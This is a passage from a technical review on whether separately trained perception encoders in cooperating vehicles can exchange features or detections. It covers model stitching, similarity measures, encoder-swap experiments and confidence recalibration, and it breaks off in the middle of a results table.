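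A joining layer might be powerful enough to do the receiver's work itself. To check, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high when they joined the networks at deep layers but low at the first few layers, where even random features preserve enough information about the image for the rest of the network to use. Low penalties near the input are therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. CKA has the same weakness, since it also measured the first layers of trained and untrained networks as similar.

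### Results without the joining layer

Cooperative perception with separately trained encoders normally has no joining layer, so the relevant test is to feed B's features directly into A. Bansal and colleagues dismiss this option in one sentence, arguing that it would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Csiszárik and colleagues measured it as a baseline and report the result in a figure caption. They give it as cross-entropy, an error measure that grows when a network puts high confidence in a wrong answer. They treated the output that the receiving network would have produced on its own as the correct answer.

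With unconverted features, the cross-entropy averaged over all depths was 4.69 for ResNet-20 and 6.99 for Tiny-10, a simple ten-layer network. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that always gave each class a probability of 10% would score ln 10, or about 2.3. Both networks did far worse, so they must often have given very low probabilities to the answers the receiver would have chosen, rather than merely becoming unsure. In a vehicle, such an error would be especially hard to notice because the output's confidence would not reveal it. The results varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of 2.91 and 1.96. The same pairs worked well together once they had a trained joining layer.

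Researchers can also compute a conversion without training on the task, using a method called direct matching. They collect both networks' features for the same images and solve for the matrix M that brings one set closest to the other, by minimising ‖XM − Y‖. On Inception V1, direct matching kept at least 98.7% of the receiver's accuracy when both networks had been trained on CelebA. On ResNet-20, it worked fairly well at some depths, but accuracy collapsed at others. The closest match on average can still be wrong in the few directions that the receiver's decision depends on.

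The joining layers also help show whether networks trained on the same data learn the same features in a different order, a question the theory left open. If they did, the best matrix would simply reorder the features, with one non-zero entry in each row. For 64 channels, more than 98% of its entries would be zero. When Csiszárik and colleagues pushed more entries towards zero, direct matching broke down once about 80 to 90% of them were zero. Training on the task still found a usable conversion at that level, but they conclude that two networks are usually related in a more complex way than a one-to-one pairing of units. Each feature of one network tends to correspond to a mix of several in the other.

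### Exchange through shared reference points

Instead of converting between every pair of networks, it is possible to describe each input in terms that don't depend on the channels. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, brings together several years of work on this idea, which he and his colleagues call relative representations. All parties agree on a set of reference inputs, known as anchors. Each network computes its features for the anchors and then replaces the features of any new input with a list of its similarities to them:

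r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_m)) )

Here e(x) is the network's feature list for input x, a₁ to a_m are the anchors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists.

Suppose the anchors are the bush from the earlier example and a signpost, and A's features for them are (0, 2) and (1, 1). The car's features (3, 1) then become the list (0.32, 0.89). In the swapped network, the car's features are (1, 3) and the anchors' are (2, 0) and (1, 1), which gives the same list. A head trained to read such lists could accept them from either network without a joining layer, which Moschella calls zero-shot stitching. He reports that it works for reconstructing images and for classifying images and text. The networks can differ in architecture or type of data, as long as the content corresponds, as it does for pictures and their captions.

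To use the method in vehicles, all companies would have to run their encoders on the same reference scenes and train their detection heads on lists of similarities, so it would not work with heads already in use. It also removes only rotations and changes of overall scale. If one channel of A becomes ten times larger, the same car's list becomes (0.03, 1.00), and a head trained on the original lists would misread it. Encoders trained on different data may also differ in which scenes they represent as similar, and the anchors can't correct this because the method depends on the similarities being the same in both networks.

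### Stitching that succeeds without matching features

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found reason to doubt the view, encouraged by the 2021 experiments, that two networks that can be stitched have learned much the same thing. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every ordered pair at every combination of residual blocks, the groups of layers that make up a ResNet. They expected high accuracy only where the depths roughly matched. But features from late in one network also worked when fed in near the start of another, although early and late layers are supposed to do different jobs. They suspected that the joining layer was producing artificial features that happened to trigger the right answer. They tested this by numerically comparing those features with the features the receiving network normally gets at that point, but the result was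 inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) produced firmer evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then tested whether similarity measures rated each layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer. Stitching with a joining layer trained on the task passed in only 64% of cases for the ResNets and 24% for the transformers, while CKA and direct matching always passed. A harder test was to identify the corresponding layer in another network of the same design. For the ResNets, CKA succeeded in 96% of cases and stitching in 35%. For the transformers, no measure exceeded 35%.

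Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to distinguish the receiver's normal features from unfamiliar ones. In most cases the detectors could completely separate the stitched features from the receiver's own, even though the stitched networks were still accurate. The joining layer was producing features that the receiver never produces itself but that still lead to the right label. They recommend direct matching instead, because it gives a high score only when the converted features resemble the receiver's own. This resemblance should matter even more in cooperative perception than in classification. A stitched classifier processes only the converted features, whereas a fusion module combines them with the ego agent's own, so features that give the right answer alone may still combine badly.

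A more basic objection is that the sender may not have the relevant information at all. Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, argued that networks can make the same predictions from very different information, and Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, supported this with increasingly extreme examples. They began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit always appeared on the same colour. One network had learned to classify by colour and another by shape. Stitched together, they were more accurate than the shape network alone. They then fed plain coloured squares to a colour network and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. The combined network identified the colours with 100% accuracy, although the images contained no digits.

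Finally, they replaced the sender with random numbers generated in clusters, one per class, and fed these through a joining layer into a network trained on ImageNet. When the inputs entered at the third of six possible points or later, the network assigned at least 96.6% of them to the intended class, compared with 76.1% accuracy on real photographs. A photo classifier stitched into the last layer of a birdsong classifier also sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88.4% accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's 78.0% on birdsong. They argue that a joining layer can succeed whenever the sender's features form well-separated clusters, whatever those clusters represent. Accuracy dropped when they added more noise around each cluster.

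The joining layer can even reassign meanings. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the layer with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well, especially at the later layers. The output label therefore depends on the joining layer's training as well as on what the two networks have in common.

### A stricter test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept this criticism but think that training the joining layer differently can answer it. Every encoder discards some information, so it represents some different inputs identically. For each training image, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's features for the noise nearly equal its features for the image. They then train the joining layer on the adjusted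 noise, with the receiver's own response to that noise as the target, and test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If both networks rely on the same information, the receiver will also treat the noise like the original image, and the joining layer will learn a conversion that works on real images. Otherwise, the receiver will respond to the noise in an unrelated way, and the stitched network will fail the test.

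The experiment used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The most dissimilar sender had learned to classify pictures by a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers appeared highly similar to a normal network's, but under the stricter test the similarity soon fell to chance level. Agreement also dropped more sharply for a network with different starting weights than for a copy of the receiver, and more sharply still for one first trained without labels. So even networks that differ only in their random seed may discard somewhat different information, and a test with ordinary images might not reveal it.

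The paper does not settle what similarity should mean. It acknowledges that there is no independent standard for checking its measure, and that it tested only image classifiers. It judges the stricter test by whether the results match reasonable expectations, such as a low rating for the pixel-reading network. By that standard, the stricter test is a clear improvement over ordinary stitching.

### Do capable networks converge on one representation?

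In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the most ambitious claim of similarity, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn different tasks or different types of data. Bansal and colleagues had earlier described a similar possibility, that all successful networks are alike inside, and called it the Anna Karenina scenario after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. Moschella's results with images and captions are consistent with this view.

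Smith and colleagues reject stitching as evidence for the hypothesis because networks can be stitched across birdsong, photographs and random noise, which have no reality in common to converge on. They don't claim that the hypothesis is false, and they note that Huh and colleagues rely mainly on similarity scores and use stitching only as supporting evidence. But the main score in the original argument, mutual nearest neighbours, can be perfect even when networks arrange whole categories differently, as with the vans and cyclists above. Revisions of the hypothesis in 2026 therefore limit the convergence to local neighbourhoods or to the relations between inputs.

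The dispute matters less for exchanging features than it might seem, because two companies' encoders would need a converter even if every good encoder learned exactly the same relations between scenes. The car, the bush and the empty road have exactly the same relations in A and in its swapped twin, yet A still misses the car in its twin's features. Convergence would make the converter easier to build, and one based on shared reference scenes might then be enough.

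### What a score can tell two agents

Whether A can use B's features directly depends on how A's later layers process them without conversion. CKA and mutual nearest neighbours are computed without those layers, and stitching tests them only after the features have been converted. A high score is therefore a good reason to try building a converter, but not to connect two agents without one.

Failed stitching is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider it fair evidence that two networks differ, since even a method prone to false successes could not connect them. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good solution for the joining layer. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from random starting values sometimes got stuck in this way, while starting from the direct match gave consistently good results. A company that fails to connect two encoders should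 therefore try that starting point before concluding that they are incompatible.

A similarity score averaged over whole feature maps can also hide mismatches that matter for safety. A feature map like the one in V2X-ViT has 8,448 cells, and a pedestrian may occupy just one of them. If two encoders represented roads, walls and parked cars similarly but pedestrians differently, the score would hardly change. Results from stitched classifiers don't settle the question either. A classifier gives one answer for the whole image and doesn't have to find a small object or place a box around it accurately, so a stitched detector could lose accuracy even if a stitched classifier loses none.

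All three measures also require both encoders to process the same inputs. Two companies can arrange this in a laboratory by exchanging test recordings, but two cars that meet at a junction see the scene from different positions. The score also applies only to the two sets of weights compared, so a software update to either encoder could make it obsolete. If the companies can run both encoders on the same labelled scenes, they can do without a similarity score. They can feed one encoder's features unconverted into the other's fusion module, count the objects it detects, and compare the result with what the ego agent detects alone.

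## Experiments that swap one agent's encoder

In a swap experiment, researchers take a working cooperative system, replace the collaborators' encoder with one from another training run, and measure detection accuracy again. Most of the evidence comes from three papers, which differ in whether the replacement encoder was trained on different data, has different settings, or differs only in its weights.

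### One architecture, two training sets

Li and colleagues ran the first study of encoders with the same architecture and different training data. They used the training sets of OPV2V and V2XSet to stand in for the private recordings of two companies. Both sets come from the same driving simulator, so they probably differ less than two carmakers' recordings would. Only V2XSet includes roadside units, and the sets also differ in the density of laser points, which varies with the size and shape of the roads.

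In one experiment, the ego agent's PointPillars encoder was trained on OPV2V, the collaborators' encoder was trained on V2XSet, and the test scenes came from OPV2V. The other experiment swapped the two datasets, so the test scenes always came from the dataset used to train the ego agent's encoder. Collaborators converted their lidar points to the ego agent's coordinates before encoding them, and all feature maps had the same shape, so the maps didn't need to be rotated or resized. The table gives AP@0.5 / AP@0.7.

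| System | OPV2V, shared weights | OPV2V, swapped encoder | V2XSet, shared weights | V2XSet, swapped encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fusion baseline | 67.9 / 60.2 | 67.9 / 60.2 | 60.6 / 40.2 | 60.6 / 40.2 |
| AttFuse | 90.7 / 81.0 | 36.1 / 13.0 | 79.2 / 64.1 | 45.1 / 32.7 |
| V2VAM | 91.6 / 84.9 | 74.7 / 56.6 | 90.2 / 81.6 | 70.6 / 53.9 |
| V2X-ViT | 90.2 / 79.2 | 42.7 / 19.5 | 88.2 / 71.2 | 50.0 / 36.4 |
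| CoBEVT | 92.5 / 85.2 | 72.7 / 55.2 | 84.4 / 66.0 | 55.5 / 40.7 |

On OPV2V, all four systems fall below the AP@0.7 that the ego vehicle achieves with only its own sensors (the no-fusion baseline). AttFuse drops from 81.0 to 13.0, which is 47 points below the baseline, and V2VAM drops from 84.9 to 56.6, which is 3.6 points below it. On V2XSet, V2VAM falls from 81.6 to 53.9 but stays well above the baseline of 40.2, and CoBEVT finishes half a point above it.

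Whether a system with swapped encoders beats the baseline can depend on the threshold. On OPV2V, V2VAM and CoBEVT beat it at AP@0.5 but not at AP@0.7, so the collaborators' features help the ego vehicle find cars but make the boxes less exact. On V2XSet, CoBEVT is instead 5 points below the baseline at AP@0.5 and roughly level with it at AP@0.7. Li and colleagues also published example scenes in which V2X-ViT and CoBEVT both miss vehicles and report vehicles that aren't there. The two-feature examples in the theory section produced the same two kinds of error.

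### Why a partial loss is harder to notice

Cooperation raises V2VAM's AP@0.7 on V2XSet by 41.4 points over the baseline when the agents share weights, but by only 13.7 points when one agent's encoder is swapped, which is a loss of two thirds of the benefit. An engineer who tested the car with cooperation on and off would still see a gain and conclude that cooperation works.

A gain of 13.7 points would not look suspiciously small either. On the real recordings of V2V4Real, feature-fusion systems with shared weights gained between 10 and 15 points at the same threshold. An engineer could easily attribute a modest gain to distant objects, sparse laser returns or heavy compression. To measure the lost accuracy, the engineer would need the score of the same system with shared weights, which two companies that keep their weights secret can't build.

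A drop to 13.0 is easier to catch. Before deployment, comparing the system's results on labelled test scenes with cooperation on and off is enough to reveal it.

### A discrepancy in the fine-tuning results

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the ego agent's encoder and fusion network on its own dataset. They kept the collaborators' encoders frozen, since one company can't easily update another company's cars. On OPV2V, three of the four fine-tuned systems still scored below the no-fusion baseline of 60.2 at AP@0.7, with AttFuse at 43.4, V2X-ViT at 36.6 and CoBEVT at 56.0. Li and colleagues write that all four fell short, but their table lists V2VAM at 72.0. On V2XSet, all four beat the baseline, with scores from 46.8 to 70.4.

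The discrepancy matters because the paper explains the supposed failure by suggesting that the frozen encoders extract poor features from scenes unlike those they trained on. This may be part of the reason, but V2VAM's collaborators also had frozen encoders and unfamiliar scenes, and fine-tuning still recovered more than half of what V2VAM had lost. CoBEVT gained less than one point from the same fine-tuning. Recovery evidently depends on the fusion module as well as on the quality of the incoming features.

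### Separating the data from the weights

Li and colleagues attribute these losses to the data. But all the agents in their comparison case share one set of weights, so the swap changes both the data and the weights.

The swap also runs the collaborators' encoder on scenes from a dataset it has never seen, where its features might be worse even for the detection head it trained with. Testing a system whose agents all share the V2XSet weights on OPV2V scenes would measure that effect. To isolate the effect of different weights, the researchers would need two encoders trained separately on OPV2V. If that pair scored about as well as the shared-weights system, the difference in data would be the likely cause of the loss. If it failed as badly as the mixed pair, separate training alone would be enough to cause the loss.

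Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on the real recordings of DAIR-V2X in *Privacy-Preserving V2X Collaborative Perception Integrating Unknown Collaborators*. The other two main papers have overlapping author lists, but this one comes from a different group. Each DAIR-V2X frame has one car and one roadside unit, so the ego agent has a single collaborator. The ego agent used PointPillars and the researchers' own fusion module, both trained on DAIR-V2X.

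The collaborator's encoder was either PointPillars or VoxelNet, and it learned either from DAIR-V2X or from V2V4Real, the dataset recorded in Ohio. Lu and colleagues first fused the features directly and later added an adapter. These are the results of direct fusion:

| Collaborator's encoder | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, same weights as the ego agent | 81.1 | 68.0 |
| No collaborator (no-fusion baseline) | 71.7 | 60.4 |
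| PointPillars, different weights, same training data | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| PointPillars, different weights, different training data | 68.2 | 58.0 |
| VoxelNet, same training data | 66.6 | 56.1 |
| VoxelNet, different training data | 68.0 | 57.5 |

At AP@0.7, cooperation with shared weights raises the ego agent's score by 7.6 points, to 68.0. Training the agents separately on the same data lowers that score by 10.4 points, leaving the ego agent 2.8 points worse off than it would be alone. Using different training data as well does not lower the score further; it is 0.4 points higher. If different data were the main cause of the mismatch, the pair trained on the same data should have scored close to the shared-weights result.

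The real position errors in DAIR-V2X don't explain this result, because the system with shared weights was subject to the same errors and still scored 68.0.

The losses on DAIR-V2X are small compared with AttFuse's 68 points on OPV2V, partly because cooperation adds less on DAIR-V2X. In the same-data condition, the loss is 1.4 times the benefit of cooperation. On OPV2V, the ratio is 1.1 for V2VAM, 1.2 for CoBEVT and more than 3 for AttFuse and V2X-ViT. By this ratio, separate training on the same data did more damage on DAIR-V2X than separate training on different data did to V2VAM and CoBEVT, the two most tolerant systems on OPV2V.

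### What the comparison leaves open

Training data may still matter. Lu and colleagues say, based on pictures of feature maps, that different training sets widen the gap between features. This effect doesn't appear in their detection scores, possibly because separate training alone makes a collaborator's features unreadable, so a further difference due to data can't lower the scores much more.

The two-feature example shows how this can happen. When network A averaged its features for a car, (3, 1), with the (1, 3) from its swapped twin, its output was 2, below the threshold of 4. Suppose the twin's training data also made it respond more weakly to this kind of car, so it sends (0.8, 2.4). The average becomes (1.9, 1.7), and A's weights (2, −1) turn that into 2.1. A misses the car in both cases, and its output is slightly higher with the weaker response. The results from DAIR-V2X therefore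 show that separate training can cause the whole loss, but they don't show how much loss different data would cause if the two encoders' channels already agreed.

The evidence is also limited. It covers one fusion module and one test set, and Lu and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs, so the 0.4-point difference between same and different data could easily be chance. They also give two no-fusion scores for DAIR-V2X, 60.4 in the comparison of encoders and 58.7 in a comparison of fusion modules, a gap four times as large as that difference. The same-data pair is 2.8 points worse than no cooperation using the higher score, but only 1.1 points worse using the lower one. With either score, the benefit of cooperation is clearly lost, but it is less certain that performance falls below that of no cooperation.

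The two detectors in the same-data pair differ in training goal as well as random seed. The researchers trained the ego agent's detector together with a fusion module and the collaborator's detector for use on its own, which could push the encoders towards somewhat different features. The result is therefore best read as a test of separate training as two companies might carry it out, not of a change of seed alone.

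### Encoders with different settings

In *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception*, Xu and colleagues changed the encoder's settings as well as its weights, using a single dataset, V2XSet. The ego agent ran a PointPillars encoder with 0.4-metre cells and 19 image-style layers, and V2X-ViT fused the features. In one swap, the collaborators used another PointPillars encoder with 0.6-metre cells, 17 layers and a slightly longer range. In the other, they used SECOND, which divides space into cubes, here 0.1 metres wide, and processes them in three dimensions.

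These encoders produce maps of different sizes, so the researchers resized the collaborators' maps by interpolation and dropped extra channels. AP@0.7 fell from 71.2 with shared weights to 26.7 with the other PointPillars and 34.5 with SECOND. The ego agent alone scored 40.2.

The replacement encoders worked well when every agent used the same one. The system scored 70.1 with the second PointPillars and 77.0 with SECOND, which is higher than the score with the ego agent's own encoder. But when only the collaborators used these encoders, the ego agent performed worse than it did alone. A company that tests its encoder only within its own fleet would therefore not detect the problem.

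The study by Li and colleagues allows an unusually close comparison with that of Xu and colleagues, because its V2X-ViT system on V2XSet has the same shared-weights score of 71.2 and the same baseline of 40.2. Changing the collaborators' training data and weights reduced the shared-weights score to 36.4. Xu and colleagues changed settings and weights but used a single dataset, and got slightly larger losses. Some of the loss in their experiment must come from the different cell sizes and the crude resizing, so the two results can't be subtracted from each other. Like the DAIR-V2X experiment, though, their results show that a large loss can occur without a difference in training data.

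The second PointPillars encoder did more harm than SECOND, even though SECOND has a different architecture from the ego agent's encoder. Xu and colleagues suggest that the PointPillars variant's cell size and range differed too much from those of the ego agent's encoder. On DAIR-V2X, it made little difference whether the separately trained collaborator used PointPillars or VoxelNet. Sharing an encoder architecture is therefore a poor predictor of whether two agents can cooperate.

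Fine-tuning improved both scores, to 48.6 and 64.8. The system was fine-tuned with one variant of each encoder and tested with another, so some of the improvement carried over to unseen encoders.

### Why some fusion modules tolerate more

In the OPV2V test by Li and colleagues, V2VAM and CoBEVT kept about two thirds of their shared-weights AP@0.7 after the swap, V2X-ViT kept a quarter, and AttFuse kept a sixth. V2VAM comes from a paper on cooperation over lossy radio links, so its design may cope better with corrupted features in general. V2X-ViT has attention layers that distinguish between kinds of agent, such as cars and roadside units. These layers didn't prevent the drop, perhaps because they were trained on agents that differed in position and role but all used the same encoder.

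The ranking doesn't hold up elsewhere, which makes these explanations less convincing. In the CoDS paper, Han and colleagues replaced the collaborators' PointPillars with a version with larger cells, and resized the maps without an adapter. The table shows how much of the shared-weights AP@0.7 remained in their experiment and in the one by Li and colleagues.

| What differs besides the weights | Test set | AttFuse | CoBEVT |
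|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | OPV2V | 13.0 of 81.0 (16%) | 55.2 of 85.2 (65%) |
| Training data | V2XSet | 32.7 of 64.1 (51%) | 40.7 of 66.0 (62%) |
| Cell size and range | OPV2V | 70.1 of 82.1 (85%) | 42.7 of 78.6 (54%) |
| Cell size and range | V2XSet | 66.4 of 73.4 (90%) | 50.8 of 74.2 (68%) |
| Cell size and range | V2V4Real | 36.6 of 46.2 (79%) | 5.9 of 41.6 (14%) |

AttFuse is more fragile than CoBEVT in the first experiment but more robust in the second. Han and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned the fusion layers after the swap, which would make their test easier. But fine-tuning doesn't explain the reversal, because CoBEVT still outperformed AttFuse after Li and colleagues fine-tuned both.

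On V2V4Real, AttFuse probably appeared to tolerate the encoder swap because it gave the collaborators' features almost no weight and detected objects from the ego agent's features alone. Han and colleagues also tried SECOND and VoxelNet as the collaborators' encoder, and AttFuse scored 36.6 with all three replacements. If it had made real use of the incoming features, its score should have varied with the encoder, as CoBEVT's did (5.9, 6.5 and 16.7). Lu and colleagues report a similar no-fusion score of 37.8 for V2V4Real, though their training setup was different.

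Attention can produce both results. In the simplest form of attention, the fusion module takes the dot product of the ego agent's feature vector with each agent's feature vector, then divides it by the square root of the number of channels. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, giving far more weight to larger scores.

For network A, the dot product of (3, 1) with itself is 10, and its dot product with the swapped twin's (1, 3) is 6. After division by √2, softmax gives A's own features 94% of the weight and the twin's 6%. The output is 0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × (−1), or about 4.7, which is higher than the 2 from plain averaging and enough for A to still detect the car.

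If the twin's features are also ten times larger, it sends (10, 30). Their product with A's features is 60, so the module that gave almost no weight to one mismatched collaborator gives this one practically all of it, and the output is 2 × 10 − 30 = −10. Separate training and different data can both change the scale of the features. A difference in scale could therefore explain why AttFuse collapsed in one experiment and held up in the other, although confirming this would require measuring the attention weights.

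For each cell, the fusion module designed by Lu and colleagues samples a few nearby points from both agents' maps and combines them with weights that it computes from the ego agent's features alone. Oversized features from a collaborator therefore can't receive extra weight, which may have kept the losses on DAIR-V2X fairly small. But the weights also can't shrink when the collaborator's features make no sense, so the module can't exclude a bad collaborator. That would be consistent with scores a little below the baseline.

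The encoder matters as much as the fusion module. *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (2026) tests systems with a collaborator whose encoder is of the same type as in training but whose lidar has 64 laser beams instead of 128. Without any special adaptation, two fusion modules fail almost completely with an encoder labelled PP6 but partly succeed with one labelled SD2. At the stricter threshold, CoBEVT scores 0.1 with PP6 and 18.8 with SD2, while the attention-based AttnFuse scores 2.3 and 25.1. In *One is Plenty* (Xia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the same labels stand for PointPillars with 0.6-metre cells and SECOND with 0.2-metre cells. The sensor changed in this test along with the encoder, so the results are little evidence of the effect of weights alone.

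Xia and colleagues also found large differences between fusion modules after conversion. They used a PointPillars ego agent, a SECOND collaborator and an existing converter called PnPDA. AP@0.7 was 40.3 with F-Cooper, which keeps the larger number in each position, and 64.6 with CoBEVT, which uses attention. F-Cooper lets through values that the converter has left too high, whereas attention can reduce their weight. No module in these studies reliably tolerates mismatched features, so a company would have to test each combination of encoder and fusion module it expects to meet.

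### Later experiments

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the basic finding, mostly in settings where the agents differ in several ways at once. *STAMP* (2025) gave four agents different sensors, encoders and tasks. For the agents that labeled each patch of ground on a map, fusing features without first aligning them made the results significantly worse. The problem therefore affects tasks other than drawing boxes around vehicles, but because the agents differed in several ways, we can't draw conclusions about the effect of weights or data.

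Maleki and Radha (2026), in *HETEROPROMPT*, state that training a model on a different dataset shifts its features, even when the sensor and architecture are the same. They compare systems that correct the mismatch against each other and against detection without feature sharing, so they don't measure how much an uncorrected shift lowers accuracy.

Song, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *HyDRA*, treat separate training as a problem in itself. They call the resulting mismatch "latent" to distinguish it from explicit differences in architecture or sensor, and warn that fusing mismatched features can contaminate each agent's own features. Their diagnosis is broader than the one Li and colleagues gave two years earlier, and it fits the DAIR-V2X result better.

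### A test with graded differences

The two studies that varied training data did not vary it gradually. Lu and colleagues compared using the same dataset with using a different one, and Li and colleagues tested one pair of datasets in both directions. Neither design can show whether a small difference between two companies' recordings causes a small drop in performance, or how large the difference must be before cooperation stops helping.

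A graded test would need encoders whose features are compatible at the start, such as copies of one trained checkpoint. One copy could continue training on OPV2V alone, while the others trained on data containing 25%, 50% or 100% V2XSet scenes. Researchers would then feed each copy's features, without conversion, to the first copy's fusion module, and repeat the test with encoders trained from scratch.

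If different data is the main cause, the fine-tuned pairs should lose accuracy steadily as their training recordings diverge. If separate training is the main cause, the fine-tuned pairs should stay close to the shared-weights score, while the pairs trained from scratch should fail even when both models were trained only on OPV2V. Several training runs for each mixture would show how much of any difference is due to chance. Testing more than one fusion module would reduce the risk of mistaking a system that no longer uses its collaborators' features for one that tolerates the mismatch.

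## Experiments on combining detections instead of features

If the ego agent can't use a collaborator's features, the collaborator can still run its own detection head and send the resulting boxes. A box's position, size and heading mean the same thing across detectors, but its confidence score may not, because each network learns its own way of scoring. Two separately trained detectors can be right at very different rates when they give a score of 0.9.

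### What a confidence score should mean

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the boxes it scores at 0.8, 80% should fit a real object:

P(box is right | score = s) = s, for every score s

To check this, a researcher runs the detector on labelled scenes, groups its boxes by score, and calculates the share of correct boxes in each group. The detector is overconfident if that share is lower than the score and underconfident if it is higher. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a PointPillars detector this way in *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework* and found that it was right far more often than its scores implied.

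Poor calibration does little harm when a detector is used alone. Average precision depends only on the order of the boxes, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. But when boxes from a second detector are added, the order can be wrong if the two detectors' scores are calibrated differently.

### How the worse box wins

When several agents detect the same car, the ego agent has to remove the duplicate boxes. The standard method is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which pools all the boxes and sorts them by confidence. It keeps the top box and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, typically 0.5. It then does the same with each remaining box in turn.

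Suppose the ego vehicle and a collaborator both box a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the car is at least 0.7. The collaborator gives its box a confidence score of 0.9, but only 60% of its boxes with that score are correct. The ego vehicle gives its box a score of 0.7, and 85% of its boxes with that score are correct. Here the collaborator's box is 1 metre too far forward, so its overlap is 0.6. The ego vehicle's box is only 0.2 metres too far forward, so its overlap is 0.9.

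The two boxes overlap by 0.67, so NMS treats them as duplicates. It keeps the box scored 0.9 and deletes the better one. The output is a single well-formed box with a high score and no sign that a better box existed. If these rates hold whenever both vehicles draw a box around the same car, the fused system will be right about 60 times in 100, compared with 85 for the ego vehicle alone.

Two identical detectors would mostly avoid this problem, even if both were badly calibrated. Their scores would be wrong in the same way, so the higher score would still usually belong to the better box. Agreement between the agents matters more than correctness here, as it does for the order of channels in a feature map. But the problem can occur even with a single detector. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) lists, among the ways that detectors miss objects, cases where a worse but more confident box causes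 a well-placed one to be deleted.

Researchers who combine detectors on one computer have known about the problem for years. *Detect2Rank* (2014) recalibrates scores before merging because its detectors were trained independently. *Fast detection of multiple objects in traffic scenes* (2015) also recalibrates scores because its detectors learned from different data.

### What different detectors cost

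Xu and colleagues also tested detection fusion in the V2XSet study that replaced the collaborators' encoders. AP@0.7 was 60.2 when all agents ran the same PointPillars detector, 51.7 when the collaborators ran a PointPillars with different settings, and 52.8 when they ran SECOND. With mismatched detectors, detection fusion therefore kept more than half of its gain over the no-fusion baseline of 40.2, whereas feature fusion without adaptation fell below that baseline.

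The paper names differences in confidence scores as the weakness of detection fusion, but this comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The replacement detectors may also have placed their boxes less accurately.

The model-agnostic framework comes closer to separating the two effects because its first step changes only the scores. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested it on OPV2V under two conditions. In the first, the other cars used PointPillars weights from a different epoch (pass through the training data), which resembles an older software version more than another company's detector. In the second, the other cars used SECOND. The table gives AP@0.7.

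| System | Same weights | Weights from another epoch | SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fusion baseline | 60.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Feature fusion | 81.5 | 67.7 | 57.1 |
| Detection fusion with NMS | 78.1 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Detection fusion, recalibrated scores | not reported | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Detection fusion, recalibrated scores and new merging rule | 81.3 | 75.0 | 78.4 |

Recalibration alone recovered 4.3 of the 9.0 points lost with the other epoch's weights and 5.3 of the 5.8 points lost with SECOND. Mismatched scores therefore seem to explain much of the loss, and perhaps nearly all of it with SECOND. These shares may be too high, because the system also discards low-scoring boxes after recalibration. Results improved even when all the cars ran the same weights, and Xu and colleagues attribute part of that improvement to this filter.

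### Recalibrating without revealing the network

Each company runs its detector on the same public, labelled dataset and fits a curve that converts raw scores into calibrated ones. The framework uses

c(s) = 1 − (1 − sᵃ)ᵇ

where a and b are positive numbers chosen to make the converted scores predict the labels as well as possible. The curve always rises, so it never changes the order of one detector's own boxes, and it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. In the example, a = 1 and b = 0.4 would turn the collaborator's 0.9 into 0.60, while a = 1 and b = 1.6 would turn the ego vehicle's 0.7 into 0.85. NMS would then keep the better box. Neither company has to disclose its weights, its architecture or its training data.

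This curve worked better than two common alternatives, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which use S-shaped curves that don't keep 0 and 1 fixed. But its training labels only distinguish vehicles from background. A calibrated score can therefore give the right probability that a vehicle is there without indicating how well the box fits.

The new merging rule, Promote-Suppress Aggregation, accounts for fit by measuring how well the boxes agree. It first groups overlapping boxes, then replaces each box's score with a weighted sum of all the scores in its group. Each score is weighted by how much its box overlaps the one being scored, and the box's own score counts in full. Finally, a softmax exaggerates the differences between these sums, and the system keeps the box whose score is clearly highest.

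Suppose a third car adds a box that fits the example car exactly, with a score of 0.5. Without any recalibration, the sums are:

- collaborator: 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.67
- ego vehicle: 0.7 + 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.75
- third car: 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.67

The ego vehicle's box wins because the third car's box supports it. With only the first two boxes, the sums would be 1.37 for the collaborator and 1.30 for the ego vehicle, and the worse box would still win. Voting also assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Two cars running the same flawed detector might agree on a bad box and outvote a better one.

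### When boxes arrive in the wrong place

Detection fusion did much worse on the real recordings of DAIR-V2X, where Lu and colleagues tested it with the same four kinds of collaborator they used for feature fusion.

| Collaborator's detector | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No collaborator (no-fusion baseline) | 71.7 | 60.4 |
| PointPillars, same training data | 69.2 | 50.1 |
| PointPillars, different training data | 72.5 | 59.3 |
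| VoxelNet, same training data | 69.1 | 50.0 |
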